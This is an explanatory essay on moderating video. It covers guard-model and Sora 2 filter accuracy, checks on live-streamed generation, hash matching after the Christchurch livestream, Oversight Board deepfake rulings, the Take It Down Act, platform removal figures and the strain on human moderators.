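A guard model can score well on average across several media and still perform poorly on video. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports an average score of 86.39% for its guard on harmful prompts across text, images, video and audio. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same guard along with 14 other models. The guard caught only 8% of harmful requests that arrived as video alone, and it flagged 47% of harmless videos from an ordinary collection.

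The other models had trouble too. The 13 that accept video caught an average of 42% of the harmful video-only requests, compared with 86% for text, 89% for images and 90% for audio. The two models that caught the most, 98% and 100%, also called about half of a set of completely blank videos harmful, so some of their correct answers were probably luck. Without them the average falls to 31%.

These were requests that someone might send to a chatbot, often with the harmful meaning turned into pictures or on-screen words, so the test doesn't measure how well the models would screen a generated fight scene. Average recall was 86% on another set, which paired videos with questions. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a guard that does well on text and images will work on video.

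### Words and sound

Sora 2's system scanned a clip's transcript as well as its frames. Transcripts are easy to check because companies already have good text filters. A guard model can also take the sound directly, and results from Omni-UBench suggest that models detect harm in audio about as well as in text. This should help with screams or threatening tones that a transcript leaves out. On-screen writing needs a check too, and *SANA-Streaming* suggests using software that reads text in the frames, which would find a private address on an envelope or a slur on a wall.

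The first Sora's filter assessed uploads, prompts and outputs together because harmless parts can be harmful in combination. This is the right approach, but harmful combinations are hard to detect. In one Omni-UBench test, the text and image are harmless separately but harmful together, and the 15 models tested detected an average of 39% of these pairs.

### Sora 2's scores in ordinary use

OpenAI published recall and false block rates for Sora 2's checks on finished clips:

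| Category | Harmful clips stopped | Harmless clips stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

The self-harm check stopped more harmful clips than any other check, but also more harmless ones. A strict threshold would produce this result and seems a reasonable choice, though it makes the tool less useful to someone filming a story about recovery.

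Suppose a generator makes a million clips and 1,000 of them contain forbidden violence. With Sora 2's rates for violence, the checks would have these results:

| | Stopped | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful clips | 951 | 49 |
| 999,000 harmless clips | 29,970 | 969,030 |

Only about one in 20,000 delivered clips would be harmful, but just 3% of the 30,921 stopped clips would be. If the same checks ran on a test set in which half the clips were harmful, that 3% would rise to 97%. OpenAI reported that 88.80% of what the first Sora's election filter flagged was a violation, but that figure came from about 500 synthetic examples. It can't be carried over to everyday use because it depends on how common violations are in the material checked.

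If each clip lasted 30 seconds, a reviewer would need 258 hours to watch everything the checks had stopped. A second automated check of the blocked clips could reduce that work. If it cleared 90% of the harmless clips and 5% of the harmful ones, 2,997 harmless clips would remain blocked instead of 29,970, but the number of harmful clips delivered would double, to about 97. That might be worthwhile for a bloody fight scene, but it wouldn't be for sexual images of children.

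Sora 2's rates come from adversarial tests, not ordinary traffic, so both the harmful and the harmless clips were probably harder to judge than usual. In ordinary use, the filter would probably block less than 3% of harmless clips, and the number wrongly stopped could be far below 29,970. Recall might also be higher in ordinary use, or it might be lower if users cause kinds of harm that the testers didn't think of. A company can measure both rates by having people review a random sample of delivered clips as well as the blocked ones. It should also limit repeated attempts.

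The published figures show little about how much checking finished clips adds to checking requests. For nudity and suggestive content in the first Sora, checking requests stopped 97.25% of violations, and checking finished clips as well raised this to 97.59%. The test set had about 200 examples, so the difference is roughly one clip.

Google has also published safety information about its video models, but outsiders can't use the statements below in a calculation like the one above, because none of them includes a recall or a false block rate. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* reports "low violation rates" when filters check both the user's input and the output. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) gave a precise figure for how often people preferred Veo 3.1 Lite's clips made from text (54.6% over 1,000 prompts), and reported that its safety evaluations had found no regression. Google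 DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) followed in May, and the company's page for the model mentions a range of evaluations and red teaming.

According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, Veo returns an error message when a request triggers a safety filter, and if a user receives fewer videos than requested, the filters have blocked some of the output. A customer testing Veo can therefore count refused requests and blocked clips separately, but can't tell from those counts which decisions were right.

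### When there is no finished clip

Some generators now produce video live. They release each short chunk as soon as it is ready, and the user can change the scene while watching. If harm appears in the third chunk, a check can stop the stream, but the user has already seen the first two chunks, and the rest of the video doesn't exist yet.

This is why Cao and colleagues, in their streaming study, counted how many harmful frames a viewer would see before each check acted. Each stream lasted about five seconds and had 81 frames in seven chunks.

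| Check | Harmful frames shown, on average | Frames checked in a harmless stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 |
| Frame checker, two frames per second | 12.10 | 11.0 |
| Frame checker, every frame | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Video model on chunks that an early warning picks out | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |

For the early warning, a small program can score the generator's internal calculations before the chunk becomes a picture. Scoring takes about two milliseconds, and the company can use the result to choose which chunks to check properly. Choosing chunks at random, with nearly the same amount of checking, let through about 16 times as many harmful frames.

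The video model also helped label which chunks were harmful, which gave it an advantage. But the ranking stayed the same when people labelled 70 of the streams, with 1.2 harmful frames when the video model checked every chunk and 3.1 with the early warning. The video model was also faster than the frame checker, so a clip-level check isn't always slower.

The early warning was less useful when requests didn't name the harm. It reduced the average number of harmful frames from 7.91 to 3.26, while the frame checker at two frames per second reduced it to 2.08. Most of this harm was visible in a single frame. The early warning also worked poorly when the instructions changed partway through a stream. It reduced harmful frames from 10.93 to 6.63, while running the video model on every chunk reduced them to 1.48. Changing the instructions is the main attraction of an interactive generator, so a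 company offering one should check every chunk if it can. In this experiment, a chunk took 1.87 seconds to generate and 0.32 seconds to check, so checking added about a sixth to the time.

Even that check judges less than a second of video at a time. In the drink-spiking clip, several seconds could pass between the man's hand covering the glass and the woman drinking, so a checker can connect the two only if it keeps earlier chunks in memory. It may then be able to stop the stream before she drinks, but the viewer will already have seen the hand over the glass. A check for flashing also needs memory, because it counts flashes over a full second, which can span two or three chunks.

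If a chunk is harmful, the company has to end the stream or restart it from a point before the harm. Changing the prompt isn't enough, because the generator keeps the scene consistent with earlier chunks, including the harmful one.

Some advice written for finished clips doesn't work in a live session. *SANA-Streaming* suggests checking frames from the beginning, middle and end of each video, but the end of a live video doesn't exist until the user has watched the rest.

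If the video is for an audience, the company can hold it back for ten seconds, as broadcasters do with live programmes, and check the sequence before anyone sees it. People playing a game or talking on a video call would notice even a one-second delay, so for those products the company has to rely more on rules it sets before the session starts, such as whose face the user may use and which kinds of scene the generator will make.

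## Moderating video after it has been posted

Platforms were removing violent and sexual video long before AI could generate it, and much of what they learned is about finding copies. After removing one clip, a platform may have to find thousands of copies, many of them edited. It now also has to find generated clips that do the same harm but aren't copies of existing video.

### The Christchurch livestream

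On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of video live on Facebook. By Facebook's count, the broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and none of those viewers reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. The police called Facebook, which removed the original video after about 4,000 views.

By then someone had posted a link to a copy on another site. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, so up to 300,000 appeared on the site before they were removed. People had cropped the video, re-recorded it from a screen or changed it in other ways, and Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also started matching the soundtrack, because some screen recordings got past the checks on the picture.

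Facebook's classifier for violent video had missed the original. The company explained that such a system needs thousands of examples to learn from, and Facebook had very little footage of real shootings filmed from the attacker's viewpoint. The classifier also had to avoid flagging streams of shooting games, which look similar and are far more common. Later that year, Facebook arranged for British police to wear cameras during firearms training to supply more footage.

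Facebook's reporting system also did not prioritize the first report of this video. It gave priority to reports about live video if they mentioned suicide, and this report gave a different reason.

A classifier built today could be trained on AI-generated examples, but the uploads it checks would also include AI-generated videos of attacks. Mistaking one of these for a real attack wastes police time. Dismissing a real broadcast as AI-generated is worse, because the reviewer may not call the police.

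Faster removal has a limited effect because copies can spread on other sites. In May 2022, Twitch cut off the broadcast of a racist shooting in Buffalo, New York, less than two minutes after the violence began. A copy on another site still received more than three million views.

### How a platform recognises a copy

Facebook stopped most of the Christchurch copies with hash matching, which recognises a known video by comparing compact fingerprints. Platforms use fingerprints that change only slightly when the picture does, because an ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel is altered.

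PDQ, a method that Facebook published in 2019, shrinks a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of greys and summarises its broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. To compare pictures $a$ and $b$, a program counts the positions at which their fingerprints differ:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}|a_i-b_i|.$$

The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions. Under a common rule, 31 or fewer differences count as a match. This allows for compression and small edits, but a heavy crop or a mirror image can push the count above 31.

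For video, the program can fingerprint one frame per second and count how many match. The 17-minute broadcast would have 1,020 fingerprints and a 30-second excerpt would have 30. The platform then has to decide which share of matching frames matters:

| Upload | Share of the upload that matches | Share of the original that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 100% | 100% |
| 30-second excerpt | 100% | 3% |
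| Ten-minute news report that includes the excerpt | 5% | 3% |
| Newly generated clip of a similar attack | 0% | 0% |

A platform that looked only for uploads containing most of the original video would miss a short excerpt. If it blocked any upload with a few matching frames, it would also block a news report that shows those frames, so a person should judge partial matches.

A newly generated clip has no match among the platform's stored fingerprints because its frames are new, and each new seed produces different fingerprints. Clips from image-to-video generators are a partial exception, because the platform may recognise the opening frame if it already has the starting picture's fingerprint.

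This kind of matching also ignores the order of the frames. The looped clip of President Biden would match the harmless footage it came from. That would help a reviewer find the original but wouldn't show that the loop had changed the footage's meaning.

Neowin's *Meta should improve safety mechanisms for the victims of explicit AI deepfakes* describes Meta's bank of deleted material, which the company uses to remove images automatically when people post them again. Somebody still has to identify the first copy. In 2024, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for relying on press coverage as a sign that someone hadn't consented to an intimate image. The press is unlikely to report a leaked picture of someone who isn't famous.

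### Two people nobody at Meta listened to

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a short, realistic video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. In it, she appears to say that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape, because white people do that too. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the councillor and another user reported the video as bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems ranked the reports too low for a person to see them. Both appealed, but no one reviewed the appeals, and the other user then took the case to the Board.

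According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, Meta's specialists examined the post after the Board selected it and still wanted to leave it up without a label. The company's rule against unwanted manipulated imagery didn't protect public figures, and Meta read the statement as being about some refugees, not all. Meta also considered the video satirical and thought it unlikely to deceive the public, because few people had reacted to it and there was no election or crisis at the time.

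On 17 September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. The majority found that it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes, while a minority thought it targeted the politician's supposed views. Most members would not have removed it as misinformation but would have given it Meta's "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation too.

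The ruling protects the councillor less than it seems to. Meta had to remove the clip because of its remarks about refugees, and a written post could break the same rule. If the clip had harmed only her, for example by falsely showing her admitting to tax evasion, it would probably have stayed up with a label under the majority's reasoning.

The second ruling that day concerned a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better menstrual health education. Someone had altered a news interview so that she seemed to announce an official health job, exercise in a gym and give dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because its rule on manipulated imagery didn't cover invented conduct. Meta's 2020 policy on misleading video had a similar gap. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video for bullying and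 harassment.

Meta promised to comply within seven days in the campaigner's case, and to act on identical content in the same context where that was technically and operationally possible. But removing identical copies of the clip would not remove the rest of the series it belonged to. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) describes the series as manipulated videos and photographs mocking her, some with tens of millions of views.

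The Board's orders about individual posts are binding, but its wider recommendations are not. Kitson reports that the Board asked Meta to use high-risk labels more often, show labelled posts lower in people's feeds, add warning screens and penalise accounts that repeatedly share misleading AI content. It also wanted the rule on manipulated imagery to cover private individuals who are falsely shown saying or doing things. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, adds that the Board asked Meta to prioritise AI content that people report. This recommendation would have helped the councillor most, because better rules only help if someone applies them to the post. According to Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, Meta had 60 days to respond and initially said only that it would review the recommendations.

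### War and election footage

User reports had failed in a similar way during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of ruined buildings and claimed it was live footage of Haifa. Six people reported the video nine times in total, and it received more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling from March 2026, describes how each of Meta's safeguards failed.

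No one at Meta reviewed the reports. A classifier sent the video to outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they had too much other material and never rated it. The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta can extend a fact-checker's rating to near-identical posts, but the Oversight Board suggested the added text may have made this version too different to match.

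Automatic labelling couldn't help either, because Meta could apply its standard AI label automatically only to still images. For video, it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, which someone running a fake news page is unlikely to do. This safeguard for pictures didn't carry over to video because of a limit in Meta's software, not because of how viewers understand motion.

The Board ruled that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label to the video. It didn't require removal, because it thought the video was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. The Board's questions also prompted Meta to investigate the page, and the company disabled three accounts for deceptive behaviour, which removed the page and the video. Disabling accounts may be a better way to deal with large numbers of generated clips, since an account that posts fakes every day is easier to recognise than each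 new fake.

In November 2025, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on protest footage with added chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that about 100,000 people saw it. Meta reduced the video's visibility outside the United States and queued it for fact-checking, but again nobody checked it. The Board agreed with leaving it up but wanted a high-risk label. The deception was in the soundtrack, so a reviewer watching without sound would have seen an ordinary protest.

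In April 2026, the Board also took up an eight-second video from the Hungarian election campaign, in which the politician Péter Magyar seems to rage about automated phone calls. Meta had left the video up, according to its *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026). In a comment on the case, EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, argued that Meta should label a clip whenever it poses a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, instead of waiting for a "particularly high risk".

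### A 48-hour deadline for intimate images

Since 19 May 2026, the US *Take It Down Act* has required platforms to let people request the removal of intimate images published without their consent, including AI forgeries. Platforms must remove the image and any "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says the duty applies broadly to websites, apps and online services where users can post their own material.

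A valid request has to identify the image, state in good faith that the person didn't consent, and include a signature and contact details. It can give the platform information that isn't in the clip. In June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on an eight-second Instagram video of a woman whose underwear is visible in a few frames. Meta had no sign that she was real and had restricted the video to adults, but the Board found that the video broke the rules. A request from the woman would have shown that she existed and objected.

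Removal requests that cover only identical copies are a weak remedy for generated video. Hash matching can find reposts, but an abuser can make a new clip of the same person by changing the random seed, and the victim then has to find that clip and send another request.

A clip can also spread widely in two days. The Oversight Board warned in *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* (2024) that even a 48-hour wait for review can be harmful. Civil liberties groups worry instead that a platform in a hurry will remove lawful material without checking the claim. The Act protects platforms that remove something in good faith and doesn't require them to hear from the person who posted it. Wrongful removal is a real risk for journalism and consensual adult work. But a platform can restore a clip it removed by mistake, and nobody can recall one that has spread,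 so the platform should hide a reported clip at once and let the poster appeal.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X the week before the deadline. The day after the deadline, the FTC announced warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. It accused them of having no process for removal requests, but stated in its template letter that this wasn't a formal finding.

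A regulator can easily see that a platform has no request form, but it needs records to prove that a platform took three days to act. The FTC (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and send the victim updates. It has also opened a website for complaints.

### Searching for a face

A victim can report only the clips she knows about. In October 2025, YouTube opened its likeness detection to creators in its partner programme, which helps them find clips they don't know about. A creator proves their identity with an official document and a short video of their face. The system then looks for that face in other people's uploads and lists possible matches, which the creator can ask YouTube to remove.

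Because the system compares faces instead of files, it can find a clip that nobody has seen before. It can also list genuine footage of the creator, so someone still has to decide whether each match is a fake, a parody or an ordinary excerpt. A search for faces won't find a cloned voice over unrelated pictures. People also have to hand over biometric data to use the system, and many victims of abuse may reasonably not want to.

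Meta has used facial recognition more narrowly, against ads that exploit celebrities. In Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*, a Meta spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was testing the technology and that many of the Board's criticisms were inaccurate.

Likeness detection wouldn't have solved the councillor's problem. She had already found the video and reported it.

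### How much video platforms remove

TikTok removed about 189 million videos between April and June 2025, or roughly two million a day. TikTok said this was about 0.7% of uploads, which implies some 27 billion uploads in three months. Automated systems removed about 164 million of the videos. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each of the rest, that would take about 209,000 hours, not counting the videos they watched and left up.

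TikTok reports that 94.4% of the videos it removed came down within 24 hours. The other 5.6%, more than ten million videos, stayed up longer. TikTok also restored about 7.5 million videos after review, or roughly 4% of removals. The true share of mistaken removals could be higher, because not everyone appeals.

YouTube publishes how many views videos had before it removed them, which is more informative than how quickly it removed them. It removed about nine million videos in the last quarter of 2023. About 53% had no views and another 27% had between one and ten, which leaves about 1.8 million with more than ten.

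None of these figures measures recall, because a platform can't count the harmful videos it never found. YouTube comes closer to measuring it by having people review a random sample of views. For the last quarter of 2020, it estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules. Platforms should publish the same estimate for AI-generated video, using reviewers who can check the original source, since people often can't recognise a fake by looking at it.

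### Removing, labelling or limiting reach

A platform should remove a sexual deepfake even if it is labeled, but choosing between removal and a label is harder for faked news footage. A label lets people still see the clip to discuss or debunk it, but some viewers will believe it anyway, as some did in the experiments with deepfake warnings.

When Meta labeled a post as manipulated media, its systems didn't reduce the post's distribution. At most, people who tried to share the post saw a warning. In the Haifa case, some Board members argued that Meta should also reduce the reach of deceptive war footage it labels. This seems right for a clip that is spreading quickly, since fewer people would then see it and need the label.

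Another advantage of reducing reach is that a platform can do it while waiting for a decision. But the wait may never end, as happened with the Duterte video. The person who posted a video may not know that the platform has restricted it, and so can't object. A temporary restriction should therefore expire unless a human reviewer confirms it within a fixed time.

Speed matters for labels too. Meta's policy team did not examine the Haifa video until the Board had selected the case, and then decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

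Moderators can also do harm by acting on real footage. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) concerns two users who appealed after Meta removed graphic videos they had posted on Instagram to raise awareness. Such footage may be the only public evidence of an attack. Wrongly labelling it as AI-generated could do almost as much damage as removing it, because the people responsible could use the label to deny what it shows. The EFCSN's lower threshold for labels is therefore sensible only for clips with good evidence of fabrication.

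### What reviewing video costs moderators

In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. It also agreed to show them videos in black and white, muted by default. The settlement doesn't prove that the work caused the harm, but Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators and found more distress among those who saw disturbing material more often.

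Feinstein, Audet and Waknine (2014) studied 116 journalists who handled violent images and footage sent in by the public. The journalists' symptoms were related more to how often they saw such material than to how long they spent on it at a time. If moderators respond similarly, a shift of several hundred 15-second clips could be worse for them than an equally long shift of a few long videos.

Neither study compared video with stills or text, so neither can show that video is more harmful to review. We might expect it to be, because a moderator can take in a photograph at a glance and look away, but may have to watch a clip to the end to judge it, without knowing when the worst moment will come. Sound may add to the strain. Some people who worked with eyewitness footage told Dubberley, Griffin and Bal (2015) that the sound was more distressing than the picture.

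Video also takes longer to review than text or still images. A moderator might read the transcript of a 30-second clip in 20 seconds and check a single frame in a second or two, but watching the clip once at normal speed takes 30 seconds.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) found that showing material in grey reduced its emotional impact on working reviewers at Google, while blurring it completely made their job difficult. A platform could go further by first showing a few small, grey stills in order, without sound. Judging by Cao and colleagues' experiment, moderators could decide many cases from the stills, but not all. If in doubt, they could play the clip after a program had checked it for dangerous flashing. For a suspected voice clone, they would have to listen to the sound from the start of the review.
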